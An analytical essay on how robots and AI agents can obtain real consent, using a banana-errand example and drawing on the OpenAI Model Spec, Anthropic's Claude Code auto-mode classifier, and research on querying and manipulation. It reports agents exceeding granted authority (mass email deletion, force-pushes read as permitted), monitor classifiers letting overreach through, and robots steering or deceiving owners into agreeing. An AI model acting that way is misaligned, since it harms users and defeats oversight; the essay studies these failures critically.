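An impact measure would count the 3 dollars, but here they don't count because the owner expects to spend them. The ordinary hurricanes don't count either. The scratch counts, and so does the steered trip if W is the value of a city.

The score uses changes in probability, not the probabilities themselves, so it excludes ordinary news. If the robot has heard that a storm will hit the town tonight whether or not it goes out, Δp is 0 and so is the gap. But the score does include background facts that make the trip pointless. If the robot knows that a neighbour is about to bring bananas, the trip adds nothing to the owner's chance of having some, while the owner thinks there will be none without it.

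The score also gives the robot some incentive to be honest. If the robot tells the owner about the scratch and the owner believes it, Δq rises to 0.9 and the gap closes, while a lie would widen the gap. But the robot could also reduce the score by persuading the owner that floors don't matter, which lowers the weight, or by neglecting its own forecasts until it no longer predicted the scratch.

A gap of 0 is not consent either, since an owner who hears about the scratch and answers "Then don't go" has the same expectations as the robot but has refused. A large gap also doesn't always call for a conversation. If the owner thinks the trip has a 50% chance of scratching the floor, and the robot knows it won't because it has new wheels, the gap is 20 dollars, but an owner who agreed to the errand despite the 50% risk has no reason to refuse it now.

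Δq is the hardest term to estimate. The robot can calculate Δp from its own model, but Δq depends on the owner's expectations, which the robot can't observe and the owner often hasn't formed. Most people who send a robot for bananas have never assigned a probability to a scratched floor, so the 1% in the table is a guess about what they would have said. In practice the robot would have to infer Δq from the command, what it knows of the owner, and what people usually expect when they send someone to the shops.

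## Reading what a command already permits

An owner who tells a robot "Get some bananas" also permits it to do things the owner didn't mention, such as open the front door, cross the street, hand over money and choose one bunch over another. *Explicit consent* is consent the owner states for a particular act, and *inferred consent* is consent the robot reads from a command, a habit or the circumstances. Any useful robot has to rely mostly on inferred consent, so it needs a way to tell where that consent stops.

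### Too many questions, and a yes that isn't enough

A robot that needed explicit consent for every step would be too tiresome to live with. In Demski's example, someone who takes cream in their coffee every morning doesn't want to discuss it each time. A robot that asked about the cream would also have to ask how much to add, which carton to use, and whether it may open the fridge.

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) make the same point about a robot that looks after elderly people in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, a paper on consent between people and robots. Getting approval for every motor movement would be a burden and might spoil the care. They suggest that consent applies to larger units of behaviour, such as picking up an object, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may not need consent to choose one random path across the kitchen over another. That seems right unless one of the paths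 crosses soft wood that the vacuum cleaner could damage.

Asking for permission can also offend. In one of their examples, a janitor cleans a hospital patient's room and throws out the empty takeaway containers along with some of the greeting cards. The janitor doesn't need permission to throw out the containers but shouldn't assume it for the cards, and even asking "Can I bin these?" would upset the patient.

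An explicit yes can be invalid, too. Suppose the owner's nephew stands over them and makes them tell the robot to hand him the purse. Sarathy and colleagues explain that consent counts in law only if the person gives it voluntarily and has the capacity to give it, which young children and very drunk people lack. A robot that only listened for a clear command would hand over the purse. To do better, it has to consider whether the owner would want this if the nephew weren't there. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, proposes a system for checking robots' permissions and concedes that it can't detect this kind of pressure, which is a particular worry in care homes and workplaces.

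### Inferring what the owner believes and wants

The robot therefore has to infer what the owner believes it will do and whether they want it done. It can observe only the owner's behaviour, which depends on their beliefs, wants and mistakes. An owner who loves the floor and thinks it is safe says "Go", and so does an owner who knows the robot will scratch it and doesn't care.

Suppose the robot scratched the hall last week and the owner has said nothing since. The robot considers three kinds of owner, with these invented probabilities:

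| Kind of owner | Probability beforehand | Chance of saying nothing in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| Has noticed and doesn't mind | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Hasn't noticed and would mind | 0.3 | 1 |
| Has noticed, minds, and keeps putting off saying so | 0.3 | 0.6 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the owner doesn't mind is now 0.38/(0.38 + 0.30 + 0.18), or 0.44. The silent week has raised it by only 0.04. After ten silent weeks it is still 0.44. By then the robot can almost rule out that the owner is putting off a complaint, but it has become correspondingly more likely that the owner hasn't noticed.

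Now suppose the robot assumes that people always notice damage to their floors and always complain if they mind. Only an owner who doesn't mind could then stay silent, so a week without complaints makes the robot certain that it has consent. That certainty comes entirely from a false assumption about people.

Value learning also depends on a model of people's mistakes. Behaviour alone doesn't provide one, because a confused person who wants one thing can act exactly like a competent person who wants another. A consent-based robot at least needs answers only about the few effects that matter to its current errand, and it can ask for them.

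### What tort law counts as consent

Sarathy and colleagues take their kinds of consent from the law of intentional torts, which covers deliberate wrongs such as touching people or taking their things without permission. Several of these kinds of consent could arise on the banana errand.

| Kind of consent | When it applies | A case from the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, express | The person is willing and says so | "Never mind the floor, it needs sanding" |
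| Actual, inferred | The person is willing and their conduct shows it | The owner holds the front door open for the robot |
| Apparent | The person isn't willing, but it is reasonable to believe they are | The owner waves to a neighbour and the robot takes it as a signal to go |
| Presumed | The person hasn't agreed, but it is reasonable to believe they would if asked | The robot scratches the hall while rushing to put out a fire |
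| Constructive | A reasonable person would agree, so the law allows the act even over an objection | A police officer stops the robot at an accident and the owner protests |

In this scheme, actual consent is a state of mind, and words or gestures are only evidence of it. Bolinger's view that communicating consent is enough is closer to contract law, which Sarathy and colleagues say is concerned with outward performance. In one case of apparent consent, a nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who has never seen a doctor and, unknown to the nurse, hates being touched. The nurse isn't liable, but on Sarathy and colleagues' account the act is still morally wrong. The nurse loses that excuse after learning how the patient feels. Similarly, a robot that has watched its owner kneel down and rub at a scratch can no longer treat the owner's silence as agreement.

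Presumed consent is the kind a capable robot is most likely to misuse. The robot knows that the owner hasn't agreed to a scratch, but it may calculate that they would probably say yes because they really want bananas. The law restricts this reasoning. Sarathy and colleagues give two examples where consent can be presumed. In one, someone pushes a child out of the way of traffic and breaks the child's arm, with no time to ask. In the other, someone taps a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions, which is minor and customary contact. Scratching a floor is neither urgent nor customary, and the robot could ask the owner, who is in the next room. Haklidir goes further and calls it *fabrication* when a robot infers the original consent from behaviour and then passes on jobs to other robots on that basis. The term fits predicting a yes and acting as if someone had said it, but it is too harsh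 for the cream in the coffee.

A person can also consent reluctantly. In another of the paper's examples, a taxi driver takes a route through a part of town that the passenger associates with a past trauma. The passenger says nothing but perhaps looks away from the window or closes their eyes. The driver could probably defend himself by pointing to the silence, but Sarathy and colleagues think he should notice the reluctance and consider another route. A robot that mentions the floor to its owner has the same reason to watch the owner's face for signs of reluctance.

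A robot can recognise a sign of consent without knowing what the sign permits. At an expensive restaurant, the head waiter asks a guest "May I?", the guest holds out their arms, and the waiter takes their coat. The same gesture would not permit the waiter to search the guest for weapons, although at an airport it would permit a search. A diner who covers a wine glass and says "Not yet" is postponing the wine, while one who says "Only if it's a Malbec" is accepting it on a condition.

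Sarathy and colleagues suggest that a robot could start to make these distinctions using rules that link each cue to the behaviour it permits, but they don't test such a robot. Someone would have to think of the restaurant and the airport in advance and write a separate rule for each.

### Writing the scope down

An owner can reduce the guesswork by stating limits, if the agent keeps track of them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on alignment at Meta, told an AI agent to suggest emails to delete from her inbox but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent had followed the same procedure for weeks on a small test inbox. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent seems to have lost the instruction from its working memory when it had to compress her much larger real inbox, and it began deleting emails. The same article reports tests by researchers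 at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of runs.

A written record outside the conversation would at least have preserved Yue's condition. OpenAI recommended such a record, called ScopeOfAutonomy, in its October 2025 rules. It has fields for the tools the model may use, restrictions on those tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, plus free text for other details. Every scope must include a timer, and when it runs out, the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents the model delegates work to must keep to the same limits. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model replies with what it plans to book, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, then waits for approval.

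Under a separate rule on side effects, the model should minimise the chance of "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting bad outcomes of actions that the user might not have intended to allow. It should also prefer easily reversed steps. For example, if a user wants old promotional emails deleted, it should offer to archive them instead.

A scratch fits OpenAI's description of a bad surprise well, but minimising the chance of a scratch is different from getting consent to it. A robot could brush its wheels, reduce the probability of a scratch from 0.9 to 0.5, and leave without mentioning the risk. Another rule, to avoid significant risks that nobody has approved, should prevent this. An even chance of a 40-dollar repair presumably counts as significant on a 3-dollar errand.

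### The 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm in the new version includes accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of the model's actions. Under this foreseeability standard, a robot would not be excused because it never checked its wheels.

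The new version also addresses presumed consent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the relevant passage. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. This rules out the robot's argument that the owner would have accepted the scratch.

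The rule on side effects has moved from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the rule now has clearer guidance on authorisation. thezvi regrets the move, but also reports Claude Opus's opinion that it makes no practical difference. The move makes some sense in terms of consent, because the floor belongs to the owner, who can agree to have it scratched and so should be able to relax a rule that protects it. However, the 2025 version also let developers override user-level rules, and thezvi found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. If developers still have that power, the company that supplies the robot's software could relax the rule too, even though it has never seen the floor.

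Some of the examples concern permission that lapses or has unstated limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who lets the model pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the model has to stop, even if the amount is still within the limit. Another user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline waives it only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

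A third user has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate cake, the model checks whether they mean to make an exception, and orders it if they do. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, it doesn't need to check, because the earlier request didn't cover that. The same reasoning helps with a standing instruction to a robot, such as "Don't use the hall when your wheels are dirty". If the owner later says "Get some bananas", the robot shouldn't assume the new command cancels the old one.

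thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already settle, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. The invoice is like this, since changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud. The scratch is harder. Nothing has changed since the owner gave the command, and no warning sign has appeared. The robot just knows something about its wheels that the owner doesn't.

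### The errand as a record

Haklidir's consent record is more formal. It is meant for robots that pass jobs to one another, where each may interpret the original permission a little more loosely than the last. The record is

C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

where H is the person consenting, A the permitted types of action, S the places, T the times, E the exclusions, and P whether the robot may delegate. For the banana errand, it might look like this:

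| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| H, person | The owner |
| A, actions | Roll, open doors, carry, pay |
| S, places | The hall, the street, the corner shop |
| T, times | 10:00 to 11:00 |
| E, exclusions | Paying more than 5 dollars |
| P, delegation | No, which is the default |

Unlike OpenAI's record, this one has no field for cost, so the spending limit has to be listed as an exclusion. With that limit, the record is enough to tell whether one of the errand's four effects is permitted.

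| Effect | What the record settles |
|---|---|
| The owner has 3 dollars less | Permitted, because paying is on the list and 3 dollars is below the limit |
| The hall floor gets a scratch | Undecided; the robot may roll down the hall, but no field covers what happens to the floor |
| The next customer finds no bananas | Undecided; the owner is the only person in the record |
| Different hurricanes strike decades later | Undecided; the record covers one hour and three places |

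A single rule for all the undecided effects would bring back the original dilemma. If the rule permits them all, the robot may cause the scratch, and if it forbids them all, the robot has to stay at home. Avoiding both results requires a way to tell which effects are material, and none of the record's six fields provides one.

Haklidir adds two checks. The first measures *scope creep*, the share of what a robot now treats as permitted that falls outside the original permission. It compares combinations of action, place and time. Rolling down the hall at 10:05 is within the permission, so the score is 0 even if the wheels are dirty.

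The second check is a risk score between 0 and 1 that combines how irreversible the action is, how long ago the person consented, how many robots the job has passed through and how ambiguous the permission was. In Haklidir's hospital example, irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and the other three factors have 0.2 each, and the robot must ask again if the total exceeds 0.45. It therefore has to ask before giving a patient medicine, which scores 0.495, but not before moving a pillow, which scores 0.215.

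Suppose the banana robot uses the same weights and the command's ambiguity is 0.2. The robot sets out at once, so the delay is 0. It is the first robot in a chain of at most five, which also counts as 0.2. If it rates the irreversibility of rolling down a hall as 0.1, the total is 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.12. If it treats the action as "scratching a floor" and rates its irreversibility as 0.5, the total is 0.28. It leaves without asking in both cases. The score has no term for how likely the damage is or whether the owner knows about it.

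These checks work better when the damage is part of the action itself. In another of Haklidir's examples, someone tells their home system to "keep the house tidy", and one robot arranges for another to throw away expired items. Any action rated 0.7 or higher for irreversibility requires the person's direct consent whatever the total, so the robots stop and list the items they would discard. Haklidir describes the notation as conceptual scaffolding that would still need practical choices and calibration.

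Haklidir's exclusions are actions, but an owner could also exclude outcomes, such as "lasting damage to the house". This would help with the floor even if the owner knew nothing about grit, because the robot would compare the exclusion with its own forecast and find a 0.9 chance of violating it. OpenAI's free-text field could hold such an exclusion. Excluding outcomes would still miss whatever the owner hadn't thought to exclude, and "lasting damage" could include the carpet wear from every trip, so the robot would again have to judge what the owner meant.

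### A classifier that looks for consent

Anthropic has tried to automate that judgement for its coding agent, Claude Code. By default the agent asks before it runs commands or changes files, and users approve 93% of its requests, increasingly without reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a second AI model, called a classifier, makes most of these decisions. The agent doesn't need the classifier's approval to read files or to edit files within the project, since users can review the edits afterwards.

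The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case that informed the design, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

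A fast filter first checks whether an action looks suspicious and has instructions to block it if in doubt. If the filter flags the action, the classifier examines it again and reasons about it before deciding whether to block it. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreach let through |
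|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but the full system lets through about 9 of the 52 cases of overreach. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server and can erase other people's work. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as permission for the next similar one.

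A better forecast would not have prevented these mistakes. The classifier had correctly identified what the force-push could do and had found a real remark by the user about the same task. But the user had agreed to a tidier set of changes, not to losing the history. A robot would make the same mistake if it correctly predicted the scratch and then reasoned that the owner had permitted it by telling the robot to go.

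Anthropic also tried a version of the classifier that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It let through less overreach than any other version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The classifier needs the messages to recognise consent, but it also misreads them. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had asked.

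One remedy would be for the system to list the material effects it expects and look for something the user said or did that covers each one. The user's wish for the task would not be enough. In the banana robot's case, the command covers the price, but nothing the user said or did covers the scratch. This may be harder than it sounds. Anthropic tried to correct the misreadings by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

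The figure of 17% is also uncertain. If the 52 cases were a random sample, 9 misses would be compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. And if the misses Anthropic examined were those 9, "most" of them could be as few as 5. The two error rates come from separate collections, so we can't tell from them how often a blocked action was overreach. If one action in a thousand were overreach, for example, 10,000 actions would include 10 cases of it, and the system would stop about 8 of them along with 40 harmless actions.

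The 52 cases also aren't a random sample, because they come from Anthropic employees' sessions in which the employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. These employees know what a force-push does and are likely to notice one. The collection leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which would include most cases like the scratch behind the coat stand.

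## Asking so that the answer is informed consent

When a command doesn't cover a material effect, a household robot has to ask its owner about it. Before every errand, the robot could find dozens of effects that the command might not cover, so it has to choose which ones to ask about. It then has to judge whether the owner understood the question and whether the way it asked produced the answer.

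### Choosing the question

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives a robot a method for choosing what to ask its owner. The method describes a house by its *features*, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is shut. The robot may change features that are free but not those that are locked. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the owner says otherwise.

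The robot in the example has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The other useful routes keep the carpet clean but involve opening a door, and two of them also involve moving a box. Only the owner knows whether the boxes contain anything fragile.

The robot starts by finding the best plan that needs no further permission. Let x(s, a) be how often it expects to take action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less, and let r(s, a) be the reward for doing so. The robot maximises

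Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a)

under two conditions. The values of x must describe a course of action that is physically possible, and x(s, a) must be 0 for every state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed. A plan with even a small chance of marking the floor therefore fails until the owner gives permission for the floor.

The robot then works out which permissions could be useful. In an invented version of the banana errand, the robot already has permission to use the back lane.

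| Way to the shop | Unknown feature it changes | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Through the hall | The hall floor | 10 |
| Through the dining room | The rug | 7 |
| Through the conservatory | The plant pots | 5 |
| By the back lane | None | 2 |
| Through the cellar | The storage boxes | 1 |

If the robot plans as if it may change anything, it goes through the hall, so the floor is worth asking about. If it plans as if it may not change the floor, it goes through the dining room, which adds the rug to the list. Ruling out changes to both adds the plant pots. With all three ruled out, it takes the back lane, and the search ends. It never asks about the storage boxes, because it would prefer the back lane even if it were allowed to move them.

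If the robot may ask the owner only one question, about one feature, Zhang and colleagues have it choose the question with the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is how much better it could have done by asking a different one.

| Question | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| May I mark the floor? | The owner refuses, but would have allowed the rug | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| May I dirty the rug? | The owner refuses, but would have allowed the floor | 10 − 2 = 8 |
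| May I move the plant pots? | The owner refuses, but would have allowed the floor | 10 − 2 = 8 |

It asks about the floor. In general, let u(q, c) be the value of the robot's best permitted plan after it asks about the set of features q, when c is the set that the owner would really allow it to change. The worst-case regret of q is

MR(q) = max [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

where the maximum is over every other question q′ of the same size and every possible c. Working with sets matters when permissions depend on each other. In the switch example, permission to move a box is useless unless the robot may also open the door behind it.

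Comparing every question takes a long time, since there are already 210 ways to pick 4 features out of 10. Zhang and colleagues shortened the search and proved that it still finds the best question. For each candidate question, the robot finds the plan that an imaginary adversary would pick as the greatest missed opportunity, and adds that plan's features to a shortlist. It skips any question it can already tell is no better than an earlier one, and stops when the shortlist stops growing.

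Across 1,500 random layouts of a simulated 6 × 6 building with 10 carpets, the method matched an exhaustive search and took much less time on larger questions. A simpler method, which adds features to the question greedily, did about as well on small questions but worse on larger ones. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about 4 features and all 10 were relevant. When it could ask about nearly all the features, even choosing them at random worked well.

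Minimising worst-case regret does not take into account how likely the owner is to say yes. If the owner allows scratches one time in ten and a dirty rug nine times in ten, asking about the floor gains 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 on average and asking about the rug gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but the rule still leads to asking about the floor. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that uses such probabilities, and their method still outperformed the greedy one except when a yes was very likely or very unlikely.

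The method also assumes that the robot knows exactly how its actions change each feature and that someone has listed the right features, neither of which is guaranteed for a real robot.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the harder case where the robot has no plan it already knows is permitted. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted plan or proves that none exists, and if none exists it stops and tells the person. In one example, two routes lead to a switch. Both change one shared feature, which the person allows with probability 0.5, and each also changes a feature of its own, which the person allows with probability 0.6. Starting with the feature most likely to be allowed takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the shared feature takes 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.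 So if every way out of the house crosses the hall, the robot should ask about the hall floor first.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) objected in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that a robot which stops when it can't avoid a side effect is no use to someone who wants the job done with as little damage as possible. They added that a person might accept some dirt on a rug if keeping it clean made the job take ten times as long. A consent-based robot is right to stop when the owner refuses. But a locked feature in Zhang and colleagues' scheme stays locked no matter how much harder that makes the job, and an owner who says "Don't dirty the rug" may be imagining a one-minute detour. If the detour takes an hour, the robot should go back and tell the owner.

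*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) is later work in which the robot also chooses the form of the question. It can ask a person to approve an action, correct it, rank it against another, demonstrate a safe one, or let it track their gaze. The robot weighs what each form is likely to teach it against the effort involved and the chance of getting a reply. In four simulations, this method did at least as well as the alternatives. The simulated person always answered accurately, though, and the robot used a classifier to extend the answers to situations it hadn't asked about. The classifier may predict damage well, but its predictions don't give the robot the person's permission to act in those situations.

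### What people say they would put up with

Surveys could help a robot decide what to ask before it knows its owner. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, ran one survey about a household robot and another about a self-driving car. They recruited 500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and invited 300 of them, all over 30, to the main surveys. They analysed 180 valid responses to each. (Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, gives 183 for what appears to be the same study.)

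| Side effect | Willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| The robot sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor | 77% |
| The car drives fast through potholes, giving a bumpy ride | 88% |
| The car brakes hard at stop signs | 57% |

Tolerance averaged 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car on a scale of 1 to 5. About half of the people in each survey said the side effects would not affect their trust in the system. Another 34% in the robot survey and 43% in the car survey said their trust might suffer if the problem didn't improve over time.

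These answers are about imaginary walls, and people may be less relaxed about their own. Even if the answers are accurate, a robot can't treat the majority's view as permission, because nearly one in four owners would mind if it sprayed their wall. The figures are better used as a starting estimate of how likely an owner is to object, which helps the robot decide whether asking is worth the interruption.

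The surveys also give a reason to ask early. About 74% of the people asked about the household robot would put up a protective sheet to keep the wall dry, and 64% of those, or just under half of all respondents, would pay 10 dollars for it if the manufacturer didn't supply one. The sheet protects the wall as the rug protects the hall floor, but an owner can only use either if the robot mentions the problem before it sets off.

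### Approval without attention

All of this assumes that the owner reads the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on whether people do. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

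The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's authorisation classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the total to 943.

In real use, people approved 97% of single permission requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some commands to run without a permission request.

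There are several reasons for caution about these figures. The testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, and they might guard their own projects better. Unless the study randomized the position of the planted command, testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with manual review while announcing that the product would become the default. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of confirming things, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the system resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

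The figure for people matters more here than the comparison with the classifier. Testers three times as vigilant would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

The contrast between 97% and 39% is harder to interpret. Most single requests are routine and should be approved, as Anthropic acknowledges, and someone may reject a plan because they thought of a better one, not because they spotted a danger. Still, people who reject two plans in five must be forming some opinion of them. To get its owner to think about the floor, a robot would probably do better to mention the scratch in a short plan for the whole errand than to ask for permission at the hall door.

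### What a question is worth

This example uses invented numbers to show how inattention affects the floor question. The chance of a scratch is 0.9, and the chance that the owner objects to one is 0.4. A scratch the owner objects to is a loss of 50, and asking is a loss of 1 in time and patience. If the robot doesn't ask, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 50 = 18.

If the robot asks, an owner who takes in the question and objects will put down a rug, which prevents the loss, but an owner who doesn't take it in will say yes. We can use the testers' results as a rough proxy for owners' attention.

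| Questions the owner takes in | Average loss avoided | After the cost of asking | Chance that an owner who said yes objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| 17% | 3.06 | 2.06 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.39 |

The question is worth asking above the break-even point of 1/18, or about 5.6%, so it is still worth asking at 17% but not at 5%.

The last column matters most for consent. Before asking, the robot puts the chance that the owner objects at 0.40. After a yes from an owner who takes in 5% of questions, it is still 0.39, so the robot has learned almost nothing from the recorded approval. Such an owner says yes 98% of the time, a rate similar to that of Claude Code users, so a high approval rate alone can't show that people agree with what they approve.

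This is why asking about everything defeats consent. Fifty questions about cream, doors and parking subtract 50 for interruptions, or 1 each. If they also lower the owner's attention from 17% to 5%, the value of the floor question falls from 3.06 to 0.9. That is less than the 1 subtracted for interrupting the owner, so the important question is no longer worth asking. If the robot asked it anyway, the owner would still say yes.

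At 5%, the calculation shows that asking is a waste of time, but that doesn't amount to permission to scratch the floor. The robot can instead take the back lane, fetch a rug itself if it has permission to move one, or find a better way to ask. Someone who is thinking about something else can easily say yes to "OK to proceed?", but they can't sensibly answer "My wheels will probably scratch the hall floor. What would you like me to do about it?" without having heard the question. It also helps to ask only about material effects, because an owner who gets two questions a week has more reason to listen than one who gets fifty a day.

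Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, made a similar calculation for a robot that has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair costs 1 and a question costs 3. A wrong diagnosis adds 10, because the robot has to undo the repair and start again. The person gives the right answer 80% of the time, a useless one 15% and a wrong one 5%. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

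acting: p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.8 + 0.15(11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The two are equal at p ≈ 0.59, so the robot should ask whenever it is less reliable than that. If a question carries a penalty of 1, the threshold rises to 0.82. With a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models and found that how often the models asked was unrelated to a fourfold change in the cost of a question. The models' stated confidence also did not predict whether they were right. In three of six combinations of model and type of failure, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the bottom of the list to the top cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6%. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision whether to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's confidence.

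That seems sound for consent too, with the owner's attention as one of the things to measure. But in the study a script plays the person, and it is as reliable on the hundredth question as on the first. Asking for consent also differs from asking for information, because only the owner can give permission. A robot can find out why it dropped a cup from its own force sensors, and in these experiments the force data identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time.

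### Answers the robot can steer

An owner who listens carefully may still give an answer that the robot's behaviour produced. In a 2024 post, "Consent across power differentials", Ramana Kumar asks how someone with a great deal of control over another person can respect that person's wishes when the more powerful person can manipulate any sign of them, even inadvertently. A babysitter may know from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in the park, and what the child will ask for at home. By choosing where to go, the babysitter largely chooses what the child will want. Kumar sets aside selfish motives, because the difficulty remains for a babysitter who loves the child.

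A robot that knows its owner well is in the babysitter's position. Perhaps it has learned that the owner agrees to a scratch on the floor 90% of the time when late for work and 40% of the time in the evening. Even if everything the robot says is true and the owner hears all of it, the time of day still strongly affects the answer. If developers reward the robot for finished errands, it will tend to ask in the morning. A robot without that incentive still has to ask at some time, and it can predict how the owner will answer at each one. It could also get a yes by tiring the owner with fifty dull questions before the one about the floor.

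Experiments suggest that robots influence people quite easily. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, a study of law and social robots. One robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by choosing a script that suited their cultural background. Another drew out intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own, and a third got people to pour orange juice over a plant. Berzuk and colleagues concede that researchers often script and stage such demonstrations for effect. They worry most that telling people about the influence may not remove it, just as people grow attached to film characters they know don't exist. If so, a warning in the instruction booklet is not enough.

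Most philosophers hold that deception about something important makes consent invalid, and Demski relied on this when he argued that a manipulated owner has not given informed consent. But the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers found that ordinary people often disagree. For "Commonsense Consent" (2020), she gave people more than two dozen scenarios in which someone agrees to something because of a lie, in settings that included sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts. Most people thought the deceived person had still consented.

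Her participants were judging consent, not *informed* consent, and someone can think that a lie was wrong without thinking that it cancelled the agreement. The results still matter for a robot that learns what consent is from human judgements, because it could learn that a yes counts even if the owner gave it after hearing the lie that the wheels were clean. Its designers would have to add a requirement of honesty separately, because the examples would not reliably teach it.

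### Whether anything helps

Kumar thinks consent requires more than one round of questions followed by an action. Respecting someone also means giving them recourse, and room to change their mind when they realise something they couldn't have anticipated. Recourse works fairly well for a scratched floor. The owner complains, the maker pays for the sanding, and the robot loses whatever it gained by asking at the right moment. Recourse works less well if the robot can influence whether the owner finds the scratch, for example by where it leaves the coat stand. Also, an owner who shares the common view of deception might find the scratch, learn that the robot lied, and still decide that they had agreed to it. So someone the robot doesn't influence should hear complaints and inspect the floor from time to time.

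When an answer depends on the moment, it helps to give the owner time to reconsider. The robot could describe the errand in the evening and wait until morning to act, so that the owner can take back a hasty yes. It could also ask twice, at different hours and in different words. If the answers differ, at least one of them depended on when or how the robot asked. Asking twice takes more of the owner's attention, so it makes sense only for serious effects. However, a robot that predicts its owner well enough could pick two occasions when the owner would say yes.

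Kumar suspects that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and to make decisions jointly. One reader agreed, and compared the robot's owner to a powerful person surrounded by flatterers. If the powerful person announces a dislike of flattery, the flatterers only have to avoid sounding flattering. Similarly, a rule that the robot must not *appear* to pressure its owner would teach it to apply pressure more discreetly.

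A household robot could reduce the difference in power between itself and its owner by knowing less about the owner. Demski's robot partly does this by limiting what it infers from the owner's remarks. But the robot needs some knowledge of the owner to choose what to mention, and the same knowledge lets it predict which wording will get the owner to agree.

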